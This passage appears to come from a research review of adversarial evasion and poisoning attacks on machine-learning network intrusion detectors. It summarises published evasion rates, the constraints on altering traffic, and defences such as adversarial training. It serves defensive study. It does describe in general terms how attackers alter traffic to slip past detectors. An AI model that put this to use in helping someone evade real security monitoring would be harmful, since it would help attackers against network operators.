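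Apruzzese and colleagues consider the most realistic attacker to be one who alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback from the detector and no access to the training data. None of the white-box tests on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 or CIC-DDoS2019 fits this description. The TIKI-TAKA attack that needed the fewest queries doesn't fit either, because it relied on feedback from an average of 357 queries per success. The description is based on expert judgment, and Apruzzese and colleagues did not measure how often intruders obtain each kind of power.

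Some researchers accept feature-space tests that preserve the links between features, keep the malicious purpose intact and avoid impossible values, such as a TCP packet larger than 64 kilobytes. Some flow collectors limit how long a flow can last, so an attacker who adds too much delay may produce two records instead of one.

Few of the attacks in their survey altered traffic. The one they consider most realistic, by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, changed packet payloads in CIC-IDS2017 using only partial knowledge of the features. It cut the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. In another, by Wu and colleagues, a program learned to add redundant data to botnet packets and evaded detection in almost 80% of cases. The program needed only dozens of queries, but it had to see the detector's output.

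### Recalculated features on CSE-CIC-IDS2018

In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from TIKI-TAKA's, tried to keep altered flow records consistent. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018 traffic from 16 February and 2 March, the days of the SlowHTTPTest, Hulk and botnet attacks. Their detector, a neural network trained with rewards for correct labels, reached 99.78% accuracy. Its training gave future rewards almost no weight, so it worked much like an ordinary classifier.

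The attack was white-box and looked for a universal perturbation, a single set of changes that the attacker adds to every malicious flow. Once the attacker has calculated it, new flows need no further calculation. The researchers divided the 76 features into three groups:

- five that the attack could change: forward packets, backward packets, forward bytes, backward bytes and duration
- eight that they recalculated from those five, such as packets per second and average packet size
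- all the rest, which stayed fixed

These rules would correct the rates in the first section's example, where a researcher doubled a flow's duration without changing its rates, but other contradictions remain. The researchers recalculated the average forward segment size but kept the mean forward packet size fixed, although the two are the same number. They also changed the duration while keeping the mean gap between packets fixed. The example flow has 17 gaps in 2 seconds, or about 0.118 seconds per gap, so doubling its duration to 4 seconds must also double the mean gap.

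The rules also let the attack set the victim's replies freely. This is defensible for the botnet, whose operator may control both ends, but not for Hulk or SlowHTTPTest, where the replies come from the victim's web server. Real traffic probably could not produce many of the altered records, although Zhang and colleagues call their constraints realistic.

The table gives the approximate share of attack flows that the detector missed under the constraints. BIM is the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps. The customized version of the universal change uses a different objective, which is to make the network's output for the altered flow resemble its output for the change alone.

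| Largest change, as a share of each feature's range | FGSM and BIM | Universal change | Customized universal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2.5% | 20% | 35% | 70% |
| 4% | 40% | 40% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues also ran FGSM and BIM without constraints. They report that BIM lost more than 50% of its performance under the constraints, but don't specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion. This drop overstates the protection the constraints give. The customized change reached 90% under the same constraints, and an attacker who works flow by flow can always use that change too, so BIM failed to find many evasions that the constraints allowed.

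Even the 4% limit can allow a large change. On the duration scale in the first section, a 4% change would make the example flow more than three times as long. The researchers altered records and do not report replaying the resulting traffic, so the 90% result applies only to the classifier.

Mohammadian and colleagues used masks on CIC-DDoS2019 to limit which features FGSM could change, but they did not recalculate the others. The lower success rates in that test therefore show the effect of having fewer features to change, not of keeping the records consistent.

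### Correlation as a substitute for arithmetic

Writing a formula for every feature takes expert knowledge. Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), in *NetDiffuser*, instead let the data decide which features an attack may change. Their method calculates the correlation r between every pair of features and converts it into a distance:

d = √(2(1 − r))

The method then groups features that are close together and allows the attack to change only the features outside these groups, which it treats as relatively independent. This left 30 changeable features in CIC-IDS2017 and 27 in CIC-DDoS2019.

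Two features that correlate weakly across a dataset can still constrain each other within a single flow. The paper gives the smallest forward packet size as an example of an independent feature. In the example flow, every forward packet has 100 bytes, so the minimum cannot rise to 110 while the mean stays at 100. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum can affect such averages but consider the dependence weak enough to ignore.

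The distance formula also wrongly treats features with a perfect negative relationship as the least related. Two features that always move in opposite directions have r = −1 and a distance of 2, the largest possible, while two that always rise together have r = 1 and a distance of 0.

NetDiffuser creates its records with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. Between steps, a white-box attack such as FGSM or PGD alters the changeable features to push the record toward a wrong label. The remaining steps then make the record more like the training data, and so more statistically plausible. But the model has learned typical patterns, not exact rules, so features that should add up exactly may not. The process also starts by obscuring the original flow with noise, so the finished record may no longer describe the same network attack.

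Kumar and colleagues report that their attack, NetDiffuser, had a success rate up to 29.93% higher than that of ordinary attacks across CIC-IDS2017, CIC-DDoS2019 and the unrelated UNSW-NB15. It also lowered the AUROC scores of two programs designed to spot adversarial examples by as much as 0.267 and 0.534. Those programs check whether a record looks statistically normal, so fooling them does not establish that real traffic could produce the record. NetDiffuser works on flow records, so these figures cannot show whether a network attack would still work after the changes.

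The researchers used 500,000 benign records from CIC-DDoS2019, more than four times the 113,828 that an earlier study took from it, so their version probably contains repeated records or flows re-extracted with different settings.

### Rewriting the packets themselves

*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that real traffic can evade these detectors. The researchers changed recorded packets and then ran the feature extractor on them, so the classifier's input included every side effect of the changes. They used three attacks from CIC-IDS2017 and three from the dataset for Kitsune, a detector that looks for unusual traffic.

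The attack first used a GAN to find feature values that were close to the malicious ones but that a substitute model classified as benign. Without needing the real detector's output, a search program then tried many versions of the traffic and kept those whose features came closest to these targets. The program could change the timing of the original packets and add packets that the victim would ignore, but it could not delete or reorder anything. The larger of two budgets allowed one extra packet for every two original ones and let the traffic take up to five times as long.

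The next table gives the evasion rate against Kitsune under this budget. Han and colleagues define this rate as the share of originally detected malicious traffic that goes undetected after the changes, not counting the extra packets.

| Network attack | Dataset | Attacker knows all features | Knows half | Knows none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet | Kitsune | 99.4% | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input) | Kitsune | 98.7% | 98.6% | 82.7% |
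| SSDP flood | Kitsune | 78.5% | 68.8% | 53.2% |
| Port scan | CIC-IDS2017 | 97.7% | 72.7% | 35.6% |
| Password guessing | CIC-IDS2017 | 71.8% | 52.4% | 49.5% |
| Distributed denial of service | CIC-IDS2017 | 55.9% | 41.2% | 33.1% |

An attacker who knew none of the exact features used other common traffic statistics and got at least 33% of the traffic in every attack past the detector. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues' view that partial knowledge is enough to be dangerous. Han and colleagues also consider full knowledge of the features plausible, because developers often publish them.

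The limits on changing the traffic mattered as much as what the attacker knew. When the attacker could add one packet for every five and take at most twice the original time, evasion rates were generally 20% to 30% lower. Such limits can stop an attack altogether, as the denial-of-service traffic shows. The changes cut its anomaly score by more than 99.99%, but the score started so high that much of the traffic still exceeded the threshold.

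Kitsune calculates its features packet by packet and contains a neural network called KitNET. The researchers also tested CICFlowMeter, the tool used to extract the features in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019, with six classifiers. An isolation forest is a set of trees used to detect unusual records.

| Classifier | Botnet, packet features | Botnet, CICFlowMeter | Denial of service, packet features | Denial of service, CICFlowMeter |
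|---|---|---|---|---|
| KitNET | 99.4% | 38.9% | 55.9% | 32.0% |
| Logistic regression | 54.7% | 40.7% | 70.6% | 36.8% |
| Decision tree | 60.4% | 30.8% | 69.9% | 35.6% |
| Support vector machine | 40.3% | 84.6% | 79.6% | 40.9% |
| MLP | 45.2% | 38.8% | 50.6% | 50.4% |
| Isolation forest | 33.6% | 37.3% | 17.7% | 26.0% |

Han and colleagues describe flow features as slightly more robust. The difference is substantial on the denial-of-service traffic, where the average evasion rate falls from 57% to 37%. The support vector machine on botnet traffic is a clear exception, so flow features do not always protect better.

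The guided search evaded detection much more often than random changes did. On the denial-of-service flows, randomly spacing out packets evaded the six CICFlowMeter detectors at most 15.5% of the time, and randomly duplicating traffic at most 5.6%. The attack also outperformed an earlier method that altered traffic with full knowledge of the detector. A white-box attacker could use the same search, so this result is better evidence of the earlier method's limits than of how much knowing the detector helps.

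### Did the altered traffic still do harm?

Han and colleagues rebuilt a test network for each of the six attacks, using virtual machines and software containers, and replayed the original and altered traffic. They compared each attack's final effect, amount of malicious activity and duration. In the botnet case, for example, the original and altered scans both found eight open devices.

The final effect was unchanged in all six cases. The amount of malicious activity fell only in the denial-of-service attacks, where longer gaps between packets reduced the bandwidth. If a gigabit-per-second flood takes five times as long, its average rate falls to 200 megabits per second, not counting the extra packets. That load might still take down a small test server but not a larger one. The same delay only makes scans and password guessing take longer.

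The replay is good evidence that the altered traffic kept its semantics, and the extra packets rarely raised alerts of their own. It is less certain that the attack would survive preprocessing, because some of the extra packets had to be ones that the victim would discard, and a firewall in front of the detector might discard them first. The main experiments include no such filter. The researchers also ran the attack offline on recorded traffic and used replay as a separate check, so they did not show an attacker adapting a live connection while the server responded.

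These results also come from small samples of 10,000 to 20,000 packets per attack, and three of the six attacks come from CIC-IDS2017, which has known faults. They show that real traffic can evade detectors that use CICFlowMeter, but they do not give an evasion rate for CSE-CIC-IDS2018 or for the DNS flows in CIC-DDoS2019.

### Poisoning with genuine flows

A poisoning attack that uses genuine flows avoids the question of whether traffic could produce the altered records. Nassiri et al. studied tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and classify a new record by comparing it with a set of labeled examples, called the context. Their evasion results are in feature space, but their poisoning attack puts genuine flows into the context. Real traffic produced those flows, so their totals, means and rates agree with each other.

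The attacker's difficulty is then getting enough access to influence the context data, which serve the same purpose for this kind of model as training data do for an ordinary classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues consider reliable access to training data unrealistic for most intruders, and the operators of a well-run detector would presumably protect its context data in the same way. The risk would be greater if the detector automatically added recent traffic to its context, because an outsider could then supply some of the examples just by sending packets. Even then, the detector would have to select those flows and give them labels that help the attacker.

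## Do defences hold up?

A defender can train the detector on altered flows, add a second model to detect signs of alteration, or remove the features that an attacker can easily change. The first two defences have sharply reduced attack success in published tests, but mostly against attackers who did not account for the defence.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training adds altered flows to the training data with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as a minimisation over worst-case changes:

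minimise over θ the average of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The part in brackets is PGD's objective, the highest loss that any allowed change in S can cause. Training adjusts the model parameters θ to keep this loss low on average. Nobody can calculate the exact worst case for a large network, so training uses an attack such as PGD to approximate it.

The linear detector from earlier shows how a defence can cause more false alarms. It gave a malicious flow a score of 0.2, and changes of up to 0.1 per feature lowered this to −0.15. Raising the bias from −1 to −0.8 adds 0.2 to every score, so the altered flow scores 0.05 and the detector catches it. But every benign flow that used to score between −0.2 and 0 now causes a false alarm.

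Adversarial training also depends on the quality of the adversarial examples. Abdelaty, Scott-Hayward and colleagues (2022) warn in *GADoT* that a model that helps to generate its own examples can learn to make weak ones rather than resist strong ones. Their method, GADoT, instead uses a separate GAN, trained on benign traffic, to produce fake benign samples. For each feature on a list, GADoT copies the training data and replaces that feature's values in the flood samples with the fake benign ones. The detector then trains on the original data and all the copies.

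Abdelaty and colleagues used GADoT to retrain LUCID, a neural network later matched by a three-feature random forest. They tested it on altered packets rather than altered feature tables, using SYN floods and HTTP floods based on CIC-IDS2017. More than 60% of malicious flows could go undetected before retraining, compared with 1.8% or less afterwards. This is good evidence that adversarial training can stop attacks that exist as real traffic, although the HTTP floods in CIC-IDS2017 are so uniform that they make an easy test.

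### Generated floods on CIC-DDoS2019

*A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* applies a similar idea to CIC-DDoS2019. The researchers kept 20 features and trained a random forest, an ensemble of five neural networks and a transformer (a network that learns how much weight to give each feature in light of the others). They then generated attack records with a GAN and replaced some of the features with benign values. They replaced five random features in the records used for retraining, and the five or nine most revealing features in those used for testing. The table gives recall on the altered records.

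| Model | 5 features, before retraining | 5 features, after | 9 features, before | 9 features, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 54.5% | 100.0% | 10.4% | 96.9% |
| Neural network ensemble | 29.1% | 58.5% | 4.7% | 16.3% |
| Transformer | 65.0% | 99.9% | 20.5% | 80.0% |

These figures are weak evidence about false alarms. The matching F1 scores imply a precision of 1 for every model, so the altered test sets contained either no benign records or too few to matter. A detector that flagged every record as an attack would have scored perfectly. The researchers also don't report how the retrained models scored on the ordinary test data, so any loss of performance there is unknown.

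Results were much less encouraging in a simulation of live traffic. The neural network ensemble flagged everything, including the normal traffic before the attack. The random forest raised no false alarms but caught only 1% of the traffic at the attack's peak. The transformer did best, with no false alarms and 69% recall. The researchers describe this traffic as unlabeled, so they presumably counted every flow in the attack period as malicious.

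In *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, Basuki and Kurniasih (2026) used the same type of generator for training and testing on CIC-IDS2017. Every model failed completely on the generated test records when its training data contained no generated records. When the training data did include them, most models scored higher on generated attacks than on real ones, which suggests they had learned to recognise the generator's output.

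Their results also show that a defence can make a detector worse in a way that an ordinary test doesn't reveal. After retraining, the decision tree's F1, averaged over the classes, fell only from 95.91% to 95.79% on unaltered data. But when Basuki and Kurniasih added slight random noise to benign flows, the tree's false alarm rate was 11% before retraining and 49% after it.

### Spotting altered flows

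Some defences leave the original classifier unchanged and add a separate detector that checks whether a record looks altered. MANDA, an earlier detector of this kind, caught 98.41% of adversarial examples at a 5% false-positive rate on NSL-KDD and CICIDS data. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million unaltered benign flows.

Alatawi combined detection with adversarial training on NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several intrusion datasets. The models learned to sort records into normal traffic, ordinary attacks and altered attacks. Adversarial training cut the average attack success rate from 0.56 (0.41 in the paper's abstract) to 0.25, and an adversarially trained ensemble of gradient-boosted trees cut it to 0.03. The ensemble completely stopped seven of the eight adversarial attacks, but the eighth, ZOO, still succeeded 27% of the time.

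Alatawi trained and tested the defence on the same eight attacks, and built all the examples against one undefended network. Another model identified with 97% accuracy which attack had produced a record, and made almost no mistakes on FGSM, PGD or ZOO. The altered records evidently carry marks of the method that made them. The defence may rely on those marks, so an attack that was not in the training data could get past it.

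The ensemble's balanced accuracy of 0.98 is its average recall over the three classes. Given that average and the success rate of 0.03, the false-positive rate on normal traffic could still be as high as about 3%.

### Removing the features an attacker can set

If a detector uses only features that the attacker cannot change, no alteration can affect its decision. But the remaining features may be shortcuts, or may not be enough to detect the attack. TIKI-TAKA's networks, for example, detected infiltration much better once the researchers restored one of the features they had removed.

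Removing the features an attacker can influence could weaken detection of DNS floods even more. Those features include packet sizes, timing and rates, which hold nearly all the useful information about a flood.

### An attacker who knows about the defence

Adversarial training moves a classifier's decision boundary, so adversarial examples built against the original classifier may fail even if new ones would be easy to find. An attacker who knows about the retraining can retrain a substitute model in the same way and attack that. If the defender has added a second model, the attacker can search for changes that fool both models at once. A defence that fails against these informed attacks works only against attackers who don't know about it.

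| Study | Dataset | Altered traffic in training | Held out for testing | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelaty and colleagues | SYN floods, and HTTP floods based on CIC-IDS2017 | Flood samples with generated benign values | Floods altered as packets | No, the attacker had no access to the detector |
| *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* | CIC-DDoS2019 | Generated floods with random features overwritten | Different choices of features, but no new method | No |
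| Basuki and Kurniasih | CIC-IDS2017 | Records from a GAN | No new method | No |
| Alatawi | NF-UQ-NIDS | Eight attacks on one substitute | No new method | No |

TIKI-TAKA came closer because its attacks queried the defended networks and differed from those used in training, but the attacks were not designed to avoid the query detector.

### Does the type of model matter?

Some models might resist altered traffic without any special training. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares three undefended models on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.2 million flows from connected devices. The researchers attacked two neural networks directly with FGSM and PGD, then tested a random forest on the altered flows from one of them.

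The random forest had the best accuracy on unaltered data, at 99.98%, but FGSM at ε = 0.01 cut it to 26.8%. Under the same attack, the network that Raj and colleagues call a CNN, which has only fully connected layers, was still 95.5% accurate, and an LSTM was 85.0% accurate. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, all three fell below 30%. The researchers attribute the forest's drop to its sharp thresholds, which a tiny change can cross, and recommend CNNs for deployment.

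The thresholds may not be the main reason. The inputs included the flow identifier, source port and timestamp, and the adversarial attack could change every feature. If the forest had learned when each network attack took place, a slight shift in the timestamp could make it misclassify flows. Its accuracy under adversarial attack was also close to the benign share of the test set, 26.9%, so it may have been classifying nearly every flow as benign.

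Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, found the opposite ranking on CIC-IDS2017. Tree-based models were far more robust than neural networks when identifiers were removed and the attacker could change only some features. Rankings of model types from one dataset and set of test conditions therefore don't reliably carry over to others.

### Does robustness help against new kinds of attack?

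Zaro mainly asked whether a detector that withstands small changes to known attacks can also detect attack types absent from its training data. Researchers sometimes substitute altered versions of known attacks for these unseen, or "zero-day", attacks. Zaro originally planned to do the same and included real unseen attacks only as a check, but the two kinds of attack gave very different results.

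The study used Liu and colleagues' corrected release of CIC-IDS2017. Zaro relabeled attempted attacks as benign, dropped addresses, ports, flow identifiers and timestamps, and removed rows with missing or infinite values, which left 2,099,971 flows. Removing exact duplicates and 28 records with conflicting labels cut this by 384,774, to 1,715,197. Zaro then excluded 36 infiltration and 11 Heartbleed flows because there were too few to test.

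The four detectors were a random forest, XGBoost, a one-dimensional CNN and an FT-Transformer, a transformer designed for tables. Each had a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on separate benign flows. Zaro ran every test five times with different random samples and measured two things:

- **Robustness:** the detector trained on all six families of attack, and Zaro then altered test flows from those families. The attacks could change 42 of the 82 features.
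- **Detection of unseen attacks:** the detector trained on five families, and Zaro tested it on the sixth. This was repeated for each family.

The attacks included FGSM and PGD, a search that used the detector's scores, and a search designed for decision trees. The robustness score is the lowest detection rate under any of these attacks with ε up to 0.2, which lets a typical feature's value roughly double. The table also includes a smaller repeat of the experiment on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three runs and no FT-Transformer.

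| Detector | 2017, unaltered known attacks | 2017, altered known attacks | 2017, unseen attacks | 2018, altered known attacks | 2018, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% | 96.3% | 28.5% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% | – | – |

On the 2017 data, robustness exceeded detection of unseen attacks by 24 to 72 percentage points. The averages hide large differences between families:

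| Unseen family, CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | XGBoost | CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

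Every detector caught distributed denial of service, probably because ordinary denial of service was still in the training data. Other results depended heavily on the random sample. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The botnet and web attack figures are especially uncertain because each run had only 221 botnet flows and 32 web attack flows to test.

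Zaro checked several other explanations. Training on earlier flows and testing on later ones left gaps of 29 to 62 points for the three models tested. Two anomaly detectors trained only on benign traffic caught 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks at the same 1% threshold. Flagging flows classified with low confidence raised XGBoost's average on unseen attacks to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's to 67.0%.

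On a sample of flows, an exact solver proved that for at least 99.8% of the attacks, no permitted change with ε = 0.2 could evade the tree models. A weak search therefore does not explain their robustness either. But Zaro's rules kept the initial window size and minimum forward segment size fixed. Both depend on the attack tool's settings, so the trees might be using these fixed features to recognise the tools.

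The gap is strong evidence that a robustness score should not be used to judge how well a detector finds new attacks. Zaro tested no defences, so the gap does not show whether making a detector more robust would help it find them. The four models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.60, but with so few models this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

### Is it worth training against impossible changes?

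Suppose malicious flows have a scaled duration of 0.3, benign flows have 0.5, and the attack stops working if its flows are stretched beyond 0.35. A threshold of 0.4 catches every working attack and raises no false alarms. If the defender instead trains against changes of up to 0.25, the detector must flag durations up to 0.55. With duration as the only feature, it would have to flag the benign flows too, with no gain in protection.

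Changes that break the arithmetic between features can cause a similar problem. No benign flow has a mean packet size that contradicts its totals, so a flexible enough model could flag such records without flagging benign traffic. A simpler model may have to misclassify some real benign flows to catch them.

The argument for worst-case training is that a detector that withstands every change in S also withstands the realisable ones. The defender doesn't have to work out which changes are possible, so they cannot wrongly rule out one that an attacker later finds. But the argument doesn't hold for realisable changes outside S. For example, padding every packet may move several features further than the limit allows.

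GADoT supports this case to some extent. It overwrote single features without keeping the rest of the sample consistent, yet the retrained detector resisted floods whose actual packets had been altered. Zaro's results also suggest that consistency may matter less than expected. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke arithmetic rules that all the original flows satisfied. In the attacks that Zaro reran with dependent features recalculated after every step, the tree models' robustness stayed at 99.8%, the CNN's rose from 90.9% to 94.3%, and the FT-Transformer's fell from 94.6% to 93.2%. Even the repaired records might not correspond to real traffic, because Zaro enforced only eight rules and sent no packets.

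## What do these results say about deployed systems?

A laboratory success rate describes how often altered flows fool one classifier on one dataset. It becomes a risk to a real network only if five other things are true:

- the tested detector resembles the detectors that organisations use
- the attacker can learn enough about the detector to choose the right changes
- the altered traffic still does harm
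- no other security control stops the attack
- evading the detector is cheaper than the attacker's other options

### Do organisations use detectors like these?

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson discussed why network operators were reluctant to adopt machine-learning detectors despite years of research. As Goldschmidt and Chudá summarise it, network detection differs from other uses of machine learning in several ways. Errors are more serious, because one missed attack can let an intruder in and every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Traffic varies enormously, and good data for testing a detector are scarce. Analysts also often can't tell from an alert what the suspicious traffic means.

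Goldschmidt and Chudá add that the same attack with the same settings will probably look different on another network. Traffic that is unusual on one network can be normal on another, and a detector gets worse over time as traffic and attacks change.

These problems have slowed adoption. Goldschmidt and Chudá report that only a fraction of network monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, 2022) reports that most of the machine learning in deployed detectors was unsupervised, meaning it looked for unusual traffic without learning from labeled attacks. Supervised detectors need expert labels, which are expensive. The paper cites an estimate that a company can label only 80 malware samples a day, while intrusion datasets usually contain millions of flows.

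Most of the tests on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019 attacked supervised classifiers, which few organisations were using to detect intrusions in 2022, though adoption may have grown since then. Han and colleagues' attack on Kitsune is closer to practice because Kitsune looks for unusual traffic, as detectors in use do.

### What a 99% score means on a real network

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 99 of the malicious flows. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign flows, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are for malicious flows.

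The share of alerts that are real is the detector's precision:

precision = r·p / [r·p + f·(1 − p)]

Here r is the recall, f is the false-positive rate, and p is the share of flows that are malicious. The detector determines r and f, but p depends on the network. The table shows results for the same detector on a million flows at three values of p, two of them taken from the datasets.

| Source of the class mix | Malicious flows | Real alerts | False alarms | Precision |
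|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 998,864 | 988,875 | 11 | over 99.99% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 169,300 | 167,607 | 8,307 | 95.3% |
| The example network | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 0.98% |

The detector is 99% accurate in every row, but almost all its alerts on the example network are false. A detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate there. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, one hundredth of the 1% rate Zaro set for the detectors in the robustness tests.

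The scarcity of real attacks also makes evasion hard to notice from the alert count. If half of the detected malicious flows start to pass as benign, the number of alerts for real attacks falls from 99 to about 50, but the total number of alerts falls by only 0.5%.

But a 50% success rate may overstate what the attacker gains, because analysts could not check all 10,098 alerts, which would take about 840 hours at five minutes each. If they checked 1,000 at random, they would find about ten real attacks without the evasion and five with it. Analysts would more likely start with the highest scores, so an attacker might benefit from lowering a flow's score even if the detector still flags it, a benefit the attack success rate does not measure.

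The rate is also measured per flow, while a defender cares about whole intrusions. If a password-guessing attack produces 100 flows that the detector would normally flag, and 90 of them evade it after adversarial changes, the other ten still raise alerts. One alert may be enough for an analyst to block the source.

### Detectors that miss attacks without an adversary

A detector can also miss attacks that nobody has disguised. To measure this, Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti built XeNIDS, a framework for testing detectors on attacks recorded on other networks. In one experiment, they reduced CSE-CIC-IDS2018, CIC-DDoS2019, UNSW-NB15 and the botnet dataset CTU-13 to the same 12 flow features and trained a separate random forest for each type of attack. The benign traffic always came from the detector's home network.

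The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, for detectors whose home network was one of this report's two datasets.

| Home dataset | Type of attack | Home attacks only | Attacks from all four datasets | The same, after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Botnet | 90.1 | 54.9 | 98.5 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Denial of service | 99.9 | 49.4 | 99.7 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Other | 96.1 | 76.1 | 97.7 |
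| CIC-DDoS2019 | Botnet | – | 54.4 | 99.9 |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | Denial of service | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | Other | – | 83.1 | 98.6 |

The detectors trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 did badly on denial-of-service attacks from other networks. Their F1 was 49.4%, which means they detected about a third of the attacks if they raised almost no false alarms. The detectors trained on CIC-DDoS2019 did much better, partly because that dataset supplied 18 of the 24 denial-of-service attacks in the test. Even so, if every attack counted equally, they must have averaged about 98% on the other six.

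Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti compare their study with earlier work by Pontes and colleagues, who also trained detectors on one of these datasets and tested them on the other. The average F1 was 64% for detectors trained on CIC-DDoS2019 and 78% for those trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

The XeNIDS test gave the detectors an advantage they wouldn't have in deployment. For each unfamiliar attack, the researchers used labeled samples to find the random forest that detected it best, then reported that forest's score. A defender facing a new attack has no such samples. The test also doesn't measure how many false alarms a detector would raise on another network, because the benign traffic never changed.

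Training on attacks from all four datasets restored the scores, but the researchers are cautious about treating this as a simple remedy. Detectors trained only on other networks' attacks reached F1 scores of 98.6% or more, but they may have learned to recognise traffic from another network rather than the attacks themselves. When the researchers compared the features used to recognise one type of botnet, they found that most differed between detectors. To be sure that a detector recognises an attack, a network's owners would have to run the attack on their own machines.

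The attack success rate excludes malicious flows that the detector already misses, because it is measured only on flows that the detector flagged. On a network whose traffic differs from the training data, an intruder may get through without modifying any traffic, and the defender would probably gain more from better training data than from resistance to adversarial examples.

### What can an attacker learn about the detector?

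*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes network detectors as "invisible" systems, where the sender of the traffic may not know whether anything happened, when or why.

This is a serious obstacle to attacks that depend on feedback, such as those in TIKI-TAKA. An attacker could buy the same product and test traffic against it, which would help most if the vendor ships every customer the same trained model, and less if each copy learns from its owner's traffic.

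In their study of indirect probing, Ennaji and colleagues use their judgment, rather than measurements, to rate how feasible different attacks are in the real world. They rate attacks that query the detector as low, transfer attacks as medium, and random changes that need no gradients as high.

Retraining makes an attacker's knowledge of a detector outdated, because a change that evaded it last month may fail once the decision boundary has moved. elShehaby and Matrawy consider evasion especially impractical against detectors that keep learning, and note that earlier reviews of practicality ignored this. But retraining on fresh traffic also gives attackers a chance to poison the training data.

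Some attacks need very little feedback. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues praise work by Nasr and colleagues in which the attacker alters live traffic without knowing which packets will follow. When the attacker cannot see the detector, this kind of attack is much more suitable than one that edits a finished flow record.

### Does the attack get past everything else?

Han and colleagues replayed their altered traffic and found that it still did harm, but researchers seldom run this test. The unaltered attacks in public datasets are sometimes the bigger problem. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite work by Catillo and colleagues showing that many denial-of-service attacks in these datasets don't work as intended or assume an unrealistic configuration.

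The classifier is also only one part of a defence. In some network detectors, traffic that matches a known signature never reaches the machine-learning model, so an adversarial change that fools the model but leaves the signature intact would not help an attack evade detection.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues describe Facebook's defences against spam to show how many obstacles a real attacker can face. The system has four layers:

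1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts, which stops attackers from querying the system many times in quick succession.
2. The access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. The activity layer looks for behavior unlike that of ordinary users, such as acting unusually fast.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, and is where the deep-learning models that researchers usually attack are most useful.

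A spammer has to get past all four layers. Facebook may respond by banning the account, removing the post, showing a test for bots or waiting, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them. A company network is a different setting, but it also has layers. Ennaji and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, list firewalls, encryption and malware detection on individual machines among the defences that work alongside a network detector.

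How much evasion matters also depends on the network attack. A flood that passes as benign still overloads its target, so the operators will soon notice it, though evasion may delay their response or make the traffic harder to filter. An intruder who wants to stay inside a network for months gains much more from evasion. Most of the malicious flows in both datasets come from floods, so average success rates mainly describe the attacks for which secrecy is least useful.

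### What do attackers do in practice?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In their conference slides, they report finding no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

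They then examined a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were simply unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

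The attackers used simple tricks on the 100 pages. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20, and left the name out of 16. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades. The researchers conclude that the attackers probably did not calculate gradients, but say they cannot be certain because a lucky guess and a calculated change can look the same.

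The researchers also examined only pages that the detector was unsure about, so their sample excludes any adversarial page that the detector confidently classified as harmless. The study shows that simple tricks are common among the uncertain cases, but it can't show how often more sophisticated attacks succeed. It also concerns web pages, not network flows.

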